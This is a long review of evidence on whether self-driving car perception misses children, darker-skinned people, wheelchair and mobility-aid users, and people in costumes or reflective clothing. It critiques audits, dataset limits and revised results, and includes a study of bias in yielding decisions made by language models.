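Suppose a car takes five images of a child and Faster R-CNN's misses are independent of one another. It would miss the child in all five about once in 830 times, compared with about once in four for a single image. It would miss an adult in all five only about once in 2.5 million times. Using five images would greatly reduce misses for both groups, but it would increase the ratio between their miss rates from 5 to about 3,000.

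Real misses are not independent, so the chance of missing the child five times is between one in 830 and one in four. Tests on single images can't narrow that range.

Still, the objection gives reasons to expect fewer misses overall, not to expect that children and adults will be missed equally often, since small size and scarce training data can affect lidar as well as cameras. The research models also have some connection to real vehicles. Li and colleagues note that one of the detectors they tested belongs to the YOLO family, which is also used in Apollo, the driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu.

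The public has seen little evidence from inside the industry apart from some internal documents from Cruise, a former robotaxi company. A company could settle the question for its own cars by replaying recorded drives and reporting how far away its full system first detected children and adults, and how often it lost track of each. The audits can't provide these figures, but they are a good reason to ask for them.

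### Remedies and their measured effects

One remedy is more training data. *Robust Self-Trained Person Detection for Vulnerable Road Users* (Kogure, Watabe and colleagues, 2021) used self-training, in which software labels new images and a detector learns from those labels. The dataset had about 3.5 million images and 9.7 million bounding boxes. The miss rate fell by up to 9.2% for adults, 8.5% for children and 6.5% for elderly people.

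The extra data improved the detection of children, but there is no sign that it narrowed the gap. Self-training may be poorly suited to narrowing it. If the software that labels the images overlooks children, they go unlabelled, and the new detector learns to treat them as background. Human annotators could label the children the software missed, but someone still has to collect the pictures. Brandão points out that privacy is an obstacle and that some countries may restrict photographing children.

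Sensor fusion has produced the largest measured improvement in recognising children. Ma and colleagues' system runs a lidar detector and a camera detector separately, then matches their boxes in the camera image. If their labels for an object differ, it keeps the lidar's position and the camera's label. This raised the score for children from 0.1 with lidar alone to 32.1, and better camera detectors gave better results. The system reached about 45 on the more lenient score, compared with 16.9 for an earlier fusion method in *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022).

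But this mainly helps with mislabelling. At every level of visibility, the fused system found a slightly smaller share of objects than lidar alone, for example 95.9% against 96.2% of those in nearly full view. It also discards anything that only the camera detects, on the assumption that the detection is probably false. It could therefore miss a distant child whom the camera detects but who returns too few laser pulses for the lidar detector. Developers who want to avoid missing children should keep camera-only detections, at least as a reason to slow down.

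Extra training can reduce one detection gap and increase another. Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained YOLOv12-S, a general-purpose detector, further on pedestrian images. With a minimum detection score of 0.75, the gap between people with legs together and legs apart fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points, but the gap between people seen from the side and from behind grew from 7.7 to 11.5. A developer who retrains a detector to help children should therefore measure every other group again.

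Some researchers have built detectors specifically for children. *Enhancing YOLOv11n for Reliable Child Detection in Noisy Surveillance Footage* (2026) trained one on images from daycare centres and also ran it on enlarged slices of each image, which makes small children easier to find. But the paper kept only the labels for children in its training and test data, so its results cannot show whether the gap with adults closed. *LTV-YOLO* uses a thermal camera, which records heat, so it works in the dark.

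Li and colleagues propose brightening images and increasing their contrast before the detector processes them, but did not test this. Their results give the idea only mixed support, since the average gap between children and adults was 18 points in low-contrast images, 21 in medium-contrast images and 18 in high-contrast images.

In their audit, switching detectors reduced missed children the most. RetinaNet missed 44% of children and Faster R-CNN missed 26%, a larger drop than any that Kogure and colleagues got from millions of extra images. A developer comparing detectors can get this benefit with little extra work, but only by measuring the miss rate for children separately.

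## The evidence on skin tone

The claim that self-driving cars are worse at detecting darker-skinned people comes mainly from two papers, one by Wilson and colleagues in 2019 and one by Li and colleagues, first released in August 2023. Li and colleagues later revised their results, and the gap they had reported disappeared. The evidence now suggests that common detectors find darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people about equally often, although they may draw less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people.

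### Sorting people by skin tone

In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial software for predicting people's gender from their faces was much less accurate for women with darker skin. Their study inspired Wilson and colleagues to sort pedestrians by the same measure, the Fitzpatrick scale, which dates from 1975. The scale has six types that predict how easily skin burns in ultraviolet light. Wilson and colleagues put types 1 to 3 in a lighter group and types 4 to 6 in a darker one.

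The Fitzpatrick scale is not ideal for this purpose. *Gender Shades*, a study by Buolamwini and Gebru, used it to classify faces, but according to *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a review of medical AI, it was never meant as a general scale of skin tone. The review also notes that researchers have questioned whether the scale gives valid and repeatable results in fairness tests. *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets* adds that its six types may not cover the full range of human skin. Annotators also cannot tell from a street photograph how easily someone burns, so in practice they judge colour.

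Using only two groups loses more detail. It separates people of types 3 and 4, who can look much alike, and puts type 4 in the same group as type 6. If a detector had trouble only with the darkest skin, the results for the combined group would understate the problem.

### A gap in how well the boxes fit

Wilson and colleagues tested eight ready-made detectors on BDD100K, a set of driving images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. All eight were trained on MS COCO, a general collection of photographs. The scores below are average precision, out of 100, averaged over the eight detectors.

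| Overlap required | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.0 | 91.4 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 67.1 | 55.9 | 11.2 |
| Average of levels from 50% to 95% | 59.2 | 54.6 | 4.6 |

They summarized the gap as 4 to 10 points across the models they tried. At 75% overlap, all eight detectors scored lower on darker-skinned people, by 6 to 16 points. At 50%, the usual standard for deciding whether a detector has found someone, two scored higher on darker-skinned people.

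The detectors found lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people about equally well but drew looser boxes around darker-skinned people. A loose box is less dangerous than a miss because the car can still respond to the person.

Part of the gap may come from how people drew the boxes. Wilson and colleagues note that the hand-drawn boxes in BDD100K often include a person's umbrella or suitcase, whereas those in MS COCO generally don't. A detector trained on MS COCO could therefore fail the 75% overlap test because its box left out a suitcase. If the darker-skinned people in the test carried more, the detector would score lower on them. When they trained one of the detectors on BDD100K instead, the gap at 75% overlap fell from 9.5 to 6.3 points. That fits this explanation, but the two training sets differ in many other ways.

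### Occlusion, darkness and training weights

To look for other causes of the gap, Wilson and colleagues first excluded everyone who was partly hidden, in case darker-skinned people appeared more often in crowds. Scores rose for both groups, but the gap at 75% overlap grew slightly, to 12.5 points.

They then separated daytime images from nighttime ones, using a detector trained on BDD100K. The daytime gap was 5.5 points, close to the 6.3 for all images, so darkness could not have caused most of the overall gap. At night, the detector did better on darker-skinned people, scoring 53.2 on them and 41.7 on lighter-skinned people, but only 15 darker-skinned people appeared in the night images.

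The third check concerned training. A detector learns by reducing its total error, and the training images contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people, so errors on them contributed more to the total. Wilson and colleagues retrained the detector with errors on darker-skinned people counting 2, 3, 5 or 10 times as much. With triple weight, the score at 75% overlap rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned people and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned people. The gap narrowed only from 6.3 to 5.1 points, a change well within the variation between training runs. With tenfold weight, the gap was 5.8 points. On this evidence, reweighting does little to reduce the gap between the groups, though it looks like an easy way to improve detection for both.

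The team warned that it could not confirm a 5-point gap. The validation set had only 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people, so the scores could be off by 8 and 17 points respectively. Confirming the gap would have taken about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. The team took some confidence from seeing the same pattern in many detectors and training settings, but those detectors were all tested on the same 100 darker-skinned people. The pattern's appearance in the larger training set, which had 789 darker-skinned people, is better evidence.

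### A 7.52-point gap that disappeared

In the August 2023 preprint, Li and colleagues reported that detectors missed darker-skinned people 7.52 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people, and news coverage repeated the figure. In the later version, the average miss rates are 30.15% for lighter-skinned people and 29.71% for darker-skinned people. The difference of 0.44 points is in the opposite direction and is not statistically significant.

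Both versions give separate results for dry weather, which show where the change came from.

| Detector | Preprint: lighter missed | Preprint: darker missed | Later: lighter missed | Later: darker missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.5% | 33.7% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| RetinaNet | 8.8% | 33.2% | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.7% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.0% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
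| ALFNet | 34.7% | 37.0% | 34.9% | 36.9% |
| CSP | 52.9% | 57.1% | 53.1% | 57.0% |
| MGAN | 44.5% | 47.9% | 44.7% | 47.8% |
| PRNet | 51.6% | 53.0% | 52.0% | 52.9% |
| Average | 26.1% | 33.4% | 25.5% | 25.9% |

Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the preprint's gap in dry weather. Without them, the average gap would have been about 1 point. In the later version, their miss rates for darker-skinned people fell by about 30 points, while those of the other six detectors hardly changed.

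YOLOX and RetinaNet are one-stage detectors, which locate and classify objects in a single step. Li and colleagues had concluded in the preprint that one-stage detectors in particular discriminate against darker-skinned pedestrians. The later results contradict this, because RetinaNet missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often and YOLOX showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

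The detectors' backbone networks, which extract features from an image, changed between the versions. In the later version, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN all use a backbone called X-101-64x4d. The two one-stage detectors also became better at finding people in general. YOLOX's miss rate for adults in dry weather fell from 28.3% to 10.5% across all the datasets.

An error in the first set of tests seems a more likely explanation than a better backbone. A better backbone could improve detection for everyone, but it less convincingly explains why the miss rate fell by nine-tenths for darker-skinned people and by only about a third for lighter-skinned people. In the preprint, YOLOX and RetinaNet both missed exactly 38.78% of darker-skinned people (306 of 789), which is odd for two different detectors. However, their results for dry weather differ slightly, so one set was not simply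 a copy of the other. Li and colleagues present the new results without mentioning the old figures or explaining the reversal, so the cause is still uncertain.

Other research also repeats the old result. For example, the 2024 paper *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* cites Li and colleagues for the claim that older detectors are more likely to miss people with darker skin. It helps to check which version the claim comes from.

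### How firm the later result is

Over all weather conditions, three general detectors in the later version missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often than darker-skinned people: RetinaNet by 3.9 percentage points, Faster R-CNN by 2.6 and Cascade R-CNN by 2.2. YOLOX also missed lighter-skinned people more often, by 1.4 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about 3 points more often to 0.2 points less often. If these people are a fair sample, the general detectors don't miss darker-skinned people much more often than lighter-skinned people.

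The results are less certain for the detectors designed for pedestrians. CSP missed 64.8% of darker-skinned people and 61.4% of lighter-skinned people. The confidence interval for this 3.4-point difference runs from slightly below zero to about 7 points. But because CSP missed more than 60% of large, visible pedestrians, its results are poor evidence of how a working car would perform.

The conclusion about low light also reversed. In the preprint, Li and colleagues wrote that low light made detection of darker-skinned people even worse. In the later version, the average night-time miss rate is 47.2% for lighter-skinned people and 44.0% for darker-skinned people. The percentages imply that only about 119 darker-skinned people appeared at night, of whom YOLOX missed three.

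The night-time comparison also leaves out people annotators could not see well enough to label, such as someone in dark clothes on an unlit road. Cameras are especially likely to miss these people.

The two papers are not fully independent. Li and colleagues used existing skin-tone labels for BDD100K, and their totals of 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people exactly match those in Wilson and colleagues' training set. Both papers therefore depend on the same labelling effort, which covered only people who appeared large in the image.

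The revised result from Li and colleagues is consistent with that of Wilson and colleagues, who also found almost no gap under the 50% overlap rule. Li and colleagues did not test 75% overlap, so their revision does not contradict the earlier finding about loosely fitting boxes.

### Newer images and other sensors

Tests on other photographs give some support to the idea that boxes fit darker-skinned people less well. *FACET* tested a Faster R-CNN detector on people whom annotators had sorted by the Monk scale, which has ten skin tones. At every overlap level, the detector found a smaller share of people in the darkest group than in any other. The differences between tones were largest at 75% overlap, as Wilson and colleagues also found.

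Hair may account for some of the difference in detection between skin tones. *FACET* compared people with the three lightest skin tones to people with the three darkest who had the same type of hair. The detector did better on lighter skin for most hair types, but not for straight or wavy hair. An effect of skin colour alone should not depend on hair type.

Xiang and colleagues' dataset of self-reported skin tones also gave mixed results. In *FHIBE*, a post about the dataset, its developers say models tended to do better on lighter skin, but this varied by model and task. The tasks included recognising faces, for which skin matters far more than for finding a clothed pedestrian. Neither set of photographs comes from driving, so they can't show how often a car would miss someone.

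*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* used DETR, a newer type of detector built on a transformer. The paper suggests that a transformer may depend less on skin because it processes the whole image at once, and so the whole person. In tests with *FACET* photographs and simulated streets, skin tone still affected performance, but the effect depended on how many people from each group were in the scene.

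The paper also introduced a new measure, the average confidence score of correct detections. A detector could find two groups equally often at a low confidence threshold but give one group lower scores. If a developer then raised the threshold to reduce false stops, the detector would miss that group more often, a gap the first test had not shown.

Other sensors should depend less on skin tone. *All-Weather Object Recognition Using Radar and Infrared Sensing* (2020) explains that an infrared camera that records heat responds regardless of an object's colour. Lidar measures distance instead of colour. How these sensors work is a good reason to expect a smaller gap, but a fair test would still compare miss rates by skin tone, because the software that interprets the sensor data can have its own biases.

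Current evidence does not support the claim that self-driving cars are 7.52 points worse at detecting darker-skinned people. It also does not justify telling the public that all cars detect everyone equally well, because it comes from research detectors and mostly covers people close to the camera.

### Whether the car yields

A car that detects two people equally well may still treat them differently, as human drivers do. In a 2015 study of crosswalks in the United States, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins found that Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white pedestrians for drivers to yield.

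Some researchers want to use general-purpose language models to make driving decisions, partly because these models can handle situations that no programmer foresaw. But the models learn from human writing and images, so they could also learn human prejudices. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in two ways.

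The first test used text alone. Qwen-3-VL, a model that can interpret images, described real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. Yoldas and colleagues checked the descriptions by hand, removed any mention of gender and kept 3,157. They made copies that were identical except for an added detail about the pedestrian, such as their gender or ethnicity. They then asked four language models whether the car should stop. Any consistent difference in their answers must come from the added detail.

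Llama-3.1, Mistral and GPT-4o stopped almost every time for most groups, but Qwen-3 did not. It stopped for 92% of pedestrians when the description gave no gender, but for only 61% of those described as female. Its decisions also varied with ethnicity and skin tone. It stopped least often for pedestrians described as paralysed, at 10% of the time. All four models stopped less often for this group, though Llama-3.1 still stopped 95% of the time.

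The second test gave models the images themselves. Yoldas and colleagues could not photograph the same scene with different people in it, so they asked each model to guess the pedestrian's characteristics and, separately, to decide whether the car should stop. They counted only scenes where the model had already judged that the pedestrian meant to cross and needed the car to stop.

The results for skin tone differed between models. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of the people it labelled as having fair white skin and for none of those it labelled as having dark skin, but SPHINX stopped for 20% of people it labelled Black and 10% of those it labelled white. Qwen-3-VL stopped more often for women (35%) than for men (28%).

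This second test is weaker evidence of bias. A dim image might lead a model both to guess that someone has dark skin and to misjudge the scene, even if skin tone has no effect on the decision. Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that the context of a scene may influence the results. The low stopping rates are also a more basic problem than the differences between groups, because a model that stops for 7% of the people it has just judged to need a stop is unfit to drive regardless of who is crossing.

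All but one of the models were small, with about 7 to 13 billion parameters, and they answered yes-or-no questions about single images or short descriptions, so the results do not show that any car on the road yields less often to Black pedestrians. The results are still a reason for developers who let a language model make driving decisions to test those decisions separately from the detector.

Developers can also withhold irrelevant information from the model. On average, the models stopped more often when they had no details about who the pedestrian was. Developers have to remove such details deliberately, because image models include them unprompted. Qwen-3-VL mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times when describing 3,346 street scenes for the first test.

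## The evidence on wheelchair users and people with other mobility aids

Disability advocates have warned that self-driving cars may fail to recognise wheelchair users. This could happen in three ways. A detector may miss the person. It may find the person but overlook the mobility aid, such as a wheelchair, walker, crutch, cane or mobility scooter. Or the software may recognise both but wrongly predict how the person will move. The benchmarks for mobility aids mostly measure whether a detector recognises the aid. Missing the aid is usually the least dangerous of the three errors, because a car should stop for a person with or without one.

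### The wheelchair that moves backward

Advocates often cite an example from Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto. One of her friends travels backward in a wheelchair. In *We Count*, a talk to a workshop on the web and machine learning, Treviranus said she had tested this case on several models built to guide automated vehicles through intersections. All of them would have driven on and hit her friend. The developers told her to come back after the models had been trained on more examples of wheelchair users. When she did, the models produced the same decision with greater confidence.

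*Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (Moura, 2022), a brief for the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund, retells the story and calls such evidence anecdotal. In its version, the system also failed to recognise the friend as a person. Treviranus's explanation in the talk suggests a different fault. She said the extra data had made the models confident that people in wheelchairs move forward, which would mean that they recognised a wheelchair user but predicted the wrong direction.

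A simple calculation shows how more data could have this effect. Suppose a model has seen 20 wheelchair users, all moving forward. One standard rule estimates the chance that the next one will move backward by adding one to the number of backward cases and two to the total, which gives 1 ÷ 22, or about 5%. After 2,000 such users, the estimate falls to 0.05%. That is probably more accurate for wheelchair users in general, but less accurate for this one, who moves backward.

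More data would help if some of it showed people moving backward. Developers could also base predictions less on what wheelchair users usually do and more on the motion the sensors measure. Lidar and radar can detect that a wheelchair is moving into the car's lane whichever way its user is facing.

The details of the test are uncertain. Treviranus dated it to 2015 in the talk but to 2013 in a podcast interview, This is HCD's *Dr. Jutta Treviranus* (2026). In the interview, she also said that a transport ministry had asked for the test and that people have sometimes retold the story inaccurately. Her article *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (2017) warns that automated vehicles may misunderstand a man who moves this way because of cerebral palsy, but it mentions no test, and the friend in the talk and the interview is a woman. Treviranus did not name the models or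 give the number of trials in either the talk or the interview.

The story is best treated as one demonstration, on models more than ten years old, of a plausible failure. It can't be used to estimate how often current cars would make the same mistake. Treviranus told This is HCD that developers still haven't solved the problem, but confirming that would require testing current systems.

### Does the detector find the person?

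Seen from the side, a wheelchair user is shorter and wider than someone walking. Vasquez, Kollmitz and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Detection of People and their Mobility Aids for a Hospital Robot*, gave their detector a set of typical outlines to look for. The pedestrian outline was 1.75 metres tall and 0.4 metres wide. The side-view outline of a wheelchair user was about 1.3 metres tall and 0.67 metres wide, so its height was about twice its width instead of more than four times. A detector that has learned mostly from upright people may give this shape a lower score.

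A seated person is also harder to detect at a distance because they are lower. If a camera shows a 1.75-metre adult as 50 pixels tall at 70 metres, a 1.3-metre outline reaches 50 pixels only at about 52 metres. A parked car also hides more of a seated person than of a standing one. From the front, a wheelchair user's thighs point towards the camera and look short, and a bag or armrest may cover part of them. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors miss people more often when a hip, knee or ankle is out of view, which suggests that they could miss wheelchair users more often too.

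But a wheelchair is also large and has a distinctive shape, so it could make its user easier to find, at least for a detector that has learned what wheelchairs look like. We need measurements to know which effect is stronger.

Standard driving datasets can't easily provide a large enough sample of wheelchair users. *PMMA* notes that datasets such as KITTI, Cityscapes and Waymo's mainly use general categories such as pedestrians, cars and cyclists, and don't distinguish people who use mobility aids. An auditor can add those labels, but Fernández Llorca and colleagues found that less than 1% of the people in six driving datasets were wheelchair users. Even at 1%, a dataset with 10,000 people would contain only 100 wheelchair users, a quarter of the number an auditor needs to tell a 10% miss rate from a 15% one.

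A fair test would compare how often a detector with ordinary training finds wheelchair users and walking people in the same places, at the same distances and in the same light. It would count a wheelchair user as found if the detector marked a person there, whether or not it recognised the wheelchair. Researchers could run a small version on the PMMA images, which show people with and without mobility aids in the same car park. They would have to use detectors that had not yet been trained on mobility aids.

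The overlap rule could also lead an auditor to count some detected wheelchair users as missed. The hand-drawn boxes in PMMA enclose both the wheelchair and its user, but an ordinary detector may draw a box around the body alone. If the hand-drawn box is 120 pixels wide and 130 tall, and the detector's box inside it is 60 wide and 120 tall, the overlap is only 46%, so the test would record a miss. An auditor could avoid this by drawing a second box around the body, or by accepting any "person" box that lies mostly inside the larger one.

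Simulation is another way to make the conditions equal. PMMA describes X-World, a set of 72,000 synthetic images that includes wheelchairs and canes.

### Does it recognise the mobility aid?

Recognising a mobility aid can help a machine decide what to do next. Vasquez and colleagues' robot guided visitors to an office, sending people with mobility aids to the lift and everyone else to the stairs. A sidewalk robot may need to leave more room for a wheelchair. NCDJ carries an account by a power-wheelchair user who was crossing a busy four-lane street when a delivery robot blocked the way.

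Several research groups have trained detectors on images of mobility aids. Their results show that a model can learn to recognise the aids, but not whether an ordinary detector, without that training, misses wheelchair users more often than people on foot.

The PMMA team recorded more than 28,000 images in a Montréal car park and divided the people in them into nine categories. The team then trained seven detectors on these categories, all of which had already been trained on a general collection of photographs. The table gives the average precision, out of 100, of the three detectors that scored highest overall. Each score is a mean over overlap levels from 50% to 95%.

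| Category | YOLOX | Faster R-CNN | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone in a wheelchair | 72.2 | 62.2 | 69.5 |
| Person in a wheelchair that someone else is pushing | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.3 |
| Person walking with a walker | 34.4 | 52.2 | 23.8 |
| Person without a mobility aid | 44.1 | 36.5 | 39.7 |
| Person with a cane | 8.8 | 8.7 | 14.0 |

These scores penalise wrong labels as well as misses, so a higher score for wheelchair users does not necessarily mean that they are easier to detect than walking people. The detectors often confused cane users with people who had no mobility aid, which lowers the scores of both categories. The team suggests this happens because a cane is thin and hard to detect.

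The images also have little variety for their number. They come from three videos recorded on one day, with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. A detector could do well on these images by learning to recognise only those three wheelchairs. Graduate students played all the parts, and none of them normally used a mobility aid, so they may have moved differently from people who do. The camera was on a four-metre pole, so its view was very different from a car's.

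*Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* found a similar pattern in 2,000 photographs from the web. One of the dataset's four classes covers everyone with a visible physical disability, including users of wheelchairs, walkers, scooters, crutches and canes. Of the five detectors tested, YOLOX did best on the stricter of two overall scores. It got 68.0 for this class and 47.8 for people labelled "non-vulnerable". The paper suggests the regular shapes of mobility aids may help detection.

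Labelling also makes this comparison unfair. The other adults are split into two classes at an apparent age of 50, and some detectors often misclassified older people as "non-vulnerable". The disability class has no age limit, so it avoids this problem. The disability sample is also small. The dataset has 942 boxes for disabled people, but only 196 of the images were for testing, so the test set would contain about 90 of those boxes if they are evenly spread.

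The hospital dataset is closer to what a robot would encounter. Vasquez and colleagues collected more than 17,000 images in a Frankfurt hospital and a university building, using a robot with a camera one metre above the floor. To protect privacy, their detector used only depth, the distance to each point in the scene. It sorted people into five classes: pedestrians, people in wheelchairs, people in wheelchairs with someone pushing them, people with crutches and people with walking frames.

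The detector's mean average precision over the five classes was 65.0, and it often mislabelled people. It classed 31.7% of people with walking frames as pedestrians. It classed 23.8% of people with crutches as pedestrians and another 26.8% as people pushing a wheelchair. The robot still chose correctly between the lift and the stairs in all 13 trial runs. It set off only after four seconds had passed and it was more than 90% confident of the label, and a car in traffic usually cannot wait like this.

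Ni, Kühnel and Jiang (2025), in *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction*, reported a much higher overall score of 89.1 for their best detector. They recorded 11,196 images with thermal cameras on poles at an intersection, in all four seasons and at different times of day and night. Their 12 classes include people with wheelchairs, crutches, rollators, walking sticks and white canes, as well as people with luggage, strollers or dogs. They give only overall scores, so we can't compare how well the detectors find wheelchair users and people with no mobility restriction.

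That score may also be too optimistic for other places. The team used 80% of the images for training and 20% for testing, all from the same cameras. If nearly identical frames of one person ended up in both groups, the test was easier than detecting someone new. Ni and colleagues warn that the model may have received too little training on rare classes, since most people in the images had no mobility restriction.

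In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) tested only whether software can tell a manual wheelchair from a powered one. This information is meant to help automated vehicles prepare for a passenger to board. They trained models on other images and tested them on 194 of the 467 photographs in their own dataset. The best model was right 92.1% of the time, recognising 94.8% of the manual wheelchairs and 83.7% of the powered ones.

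Since 147 of the 194 photographs show manual wheelchairs, a program that always answered "manual" would be right 76% of the time. One of the four models did no better than that. Every photograph shows a wheelchair and the models only have to name its type, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether a car would detect a wheelchair user in the street. The team removed all images of children from the benchmark.

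When the team checked its own labels, two annotators agreed perfectly on whether someone was sitting in the wheelchair, but their kappa for how much of the wheelchair was hidden was 0.05, barely better than chance. An auditor who wants to compare equally visible people therefore needs a precise rule for judging visibility, such as counting the joints in view.

### Does it predict the movement?

Wheelchair users move differently from people who are walking. Their legs stay still while the chair rolls, so a predictor that relies on leg movement might mistake a moving person for a stationary one. Wheelchairs can also speed up on a slope. They can't move sideways or climb a high kerb, so a user may have to travel along the road to reach a ramp. These differences are reasons to test predictors on wheelchair users, but they don't show that current predictors fail.

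The software must also estimate how much space the person takes up. Ahmed and colleagues cite dimensions of 0.87 by 1.51 metres for the largest powered chairs. If the planner reserves only enough room for a standing person, the car or robot may pass too close to the wheels or footrests.

Ni and colleagues found that the crossing time sufficient for 95% of people with walking impairments was 5.8 seconds longer than for the general population. A car travelling at 30 mph covers nearly 80 metres in that time. Software that uses an average crossing time could therefore predict that a lane will be clear when someone is still in it, unless it keeps measuring the person's position.

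To keep measuring, the software must keep track of the person between detections. Ni and colleagues designed a traffic light that stays green for longer while someone with a mobility restriction is crossing. The system gave enough time in only 32.3% of cases when it assumed that a person had left after one frame without a detection, but in 95.4% when it waited for two such frames in a row. The frames were about a third of a second apart, so waiting for the second added little delay.

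Tracking, which also uses earlier detections, similarly helped the hospital robot. In a test where people often blocked one another from view, it raised the share of people found from 64.8% to 73.3%. These figures combine all five classes, so they don't show whether tracking helped the robot find wheelchair users as much as people walking.

PMMA tested three trackers and found that they could still lose people often. One test video had 35 true tracks, but the best-scoring combination of detector and tracker split them into 451. In the other, the best combination produced 34 tracks instead of 17. Each new track may lose the person's history, as happened in Tempe.

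In the first of those videos, wheelchair users had better tracking scores than people without mobility aids. This is encouraging, but it comes from the same three wheelchairs, and wrong labels lower these scores too. None of these tests checked whether the software could predict where a wheelchair user would go next. To find out, a developer could record wheelchair users and people on foot at real crossings and compare how far the predicted positions for each group are from the actual ones one, two and three seconds later. The recordings should include people who move backward.

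### Blind pedestrians

A detector may find a blind pedestrian as easily as anyone else and still miss the white cane. The car's software might then predict that the person will notice the car and wait. The car might also rely on flashing lights or a written message to communicate, which the person can't see.

Ni and colleagues include a class for people with white canes, but the overall score doesn't measure how well the detector recognised them. This group had the longest extra crossing time, at 7.9 seconds. Thin canes were hard to recognise in the PMMA images, but those images came from a visible-light camera and had a different mix of categories, so the result may not apply to white canes in thermal images.

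There is even less evidence on people with guide dogs. *Outlier bias*, a paper on how AI handles unusual cases, asserts that the technologies have failed to "see" or comprehend both wheelchair riders and people walking with service animals. Ni and colleagues' class for people with dogs does not separate guide dogs from pets. A useful test would include both kinds of dog and check whether the car waits for a blind pedestrian who pauses at the kerb to listen.

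### Deaths among wheelchair users

Wheelchair users already appear to face a higher risk from human drivers. Ni and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis of US pedestrian deaths in road crashes, in which Kraemer and Benton found a mortality rate 36% higher among wheelchair users.

The 36% higher death rate could arise because cars hit wheelchair users more often, because their injuries are worse, or both, so it doesn't mean that a wheelchair user is 36% more likely to die when hit. The figure also can't show why the crashes happened. Drivers may fail to see a seated person, but missing ramps and blocked sidewalks can also force wheelchair users into the road.

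Kraemer and Benton used capture–recapture, a method that estimates how many cases are missing from incomplete records by measuring how much two sets of records overlap. Regulators could reduce the need for such estimates for self-driving cars by requiring companies to report whether a pedestrian in a crash was using a mobility aid and when the car first detected them.

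## Costumes, reflective clothing and unusual postures

No developer or researcher appears to have published a miss rate for people in costumes. The nearest controlled evidence comes from night-time tests of emergency braking, in which some cars did not respond to a dummy in reflective clothing. Image audits also show that posture and hidden legs affect detection. These results make it plausible that costumes cause misses, but they don't show how often.

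Even ordinary clothing has received little study. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* dressed its simulated pedestrians in similar clothes so that clothing would not distort the comparison of skin tones. The paper raises the question of how clothing affects detection, but its team had no data on the same person in different outfits.

### What developers have said about Halloween

On Halloween, children walk around in costumes after dark. In a safety post, Waymo (2019) cites a National Safety Council figure that cars are twice as likely to hit and kill children on Halloween as on any other day.

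Waymo's *Making sure our software won’t get spooked by vampires* (2015) describes how the company, then Google's self-driving project, asked employees' costumed children to spend time around its parked cars to give the sensors and software practice in recognising them. One child came as a Minecraft character made of painted cardboard boxes, and another costume looked like a papier-mâché Jupiter with legs, according to IndustryWeek's *Google's Self-Driving Cars Learn to Behave Around Children*. Because the cars were parked, the recordings would not show how early a moving car detects such a costume.

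A Google spokesman told IndustryWeek that the car sorted objects into four classes: pedestrian, cycle, vehicle and other. It could easily classify a person in a Jupiter costume as "other". That isn't necessarily dangerous if the car expects "other" objects to move, but Uber's software in Tempe treated them as stationary.

By 2019, Waymo was describing a way to handle costumes without identifying them. It said its cars proceed more cautiously when the software detects something unfamiliar, such as people dancing in inflatable dinosaur suits. This approach is sensible, but it works only if the software detects that the scene is unusual. If it classifies a child in cardboard boxes as a pile of boxes with high confidence, the car may not drive more cautiously. Waymo gave no measurements, and said its trained human drivers would be extra vigilant that week. Cruise acknowledged internally that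 it lacked data on children in costumes.

Waymo now also simulates rare scenes. Waymo (2026), in a post introducing its World Model simulator, lists a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex among its examples, but doesn't report how well the car detected the pedestrian. The simulator produces both camera images and lidar points, and engineers can change a scene with a written prompt, so they could put the same pedestrian in many outfits and compare how well the car detects each one. But the model only predicts how laser pulses would return from an inflatable suit, so Waymo would need to check some of the simulated lidar points against measurements of a real suit.

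Waymo probably has enough real recordings to measure how costumes affect detection. Its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026, and the company said in 2019 that it drove every night of the year. It could report how far away its cars first detected people in costume, compared with people in ordinary clothes on the same streets. A smaller developer could have volunteers walk the same route with and without a costume, which would rule out differences in height, distance and light.

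### Reflective clothing and emergency braking

*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) reports tests of three 2023 SUVs by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers. Each car approached a crosswalk at 25 mph at night while an adult-sized dummy crossed in front of it. The dummy wore all black, all white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The crosswalk had either no street lighting or lighting of 10 or 20 lux. US federal guidance recommends 20 lux.

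The table uses results from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). It shows the average percentage by which the car reduced its speed before reaching the dummy, with low-beam headlights on. A figure below 100% means the car hit the dummy in at least one run.

| Car | Street lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
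| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
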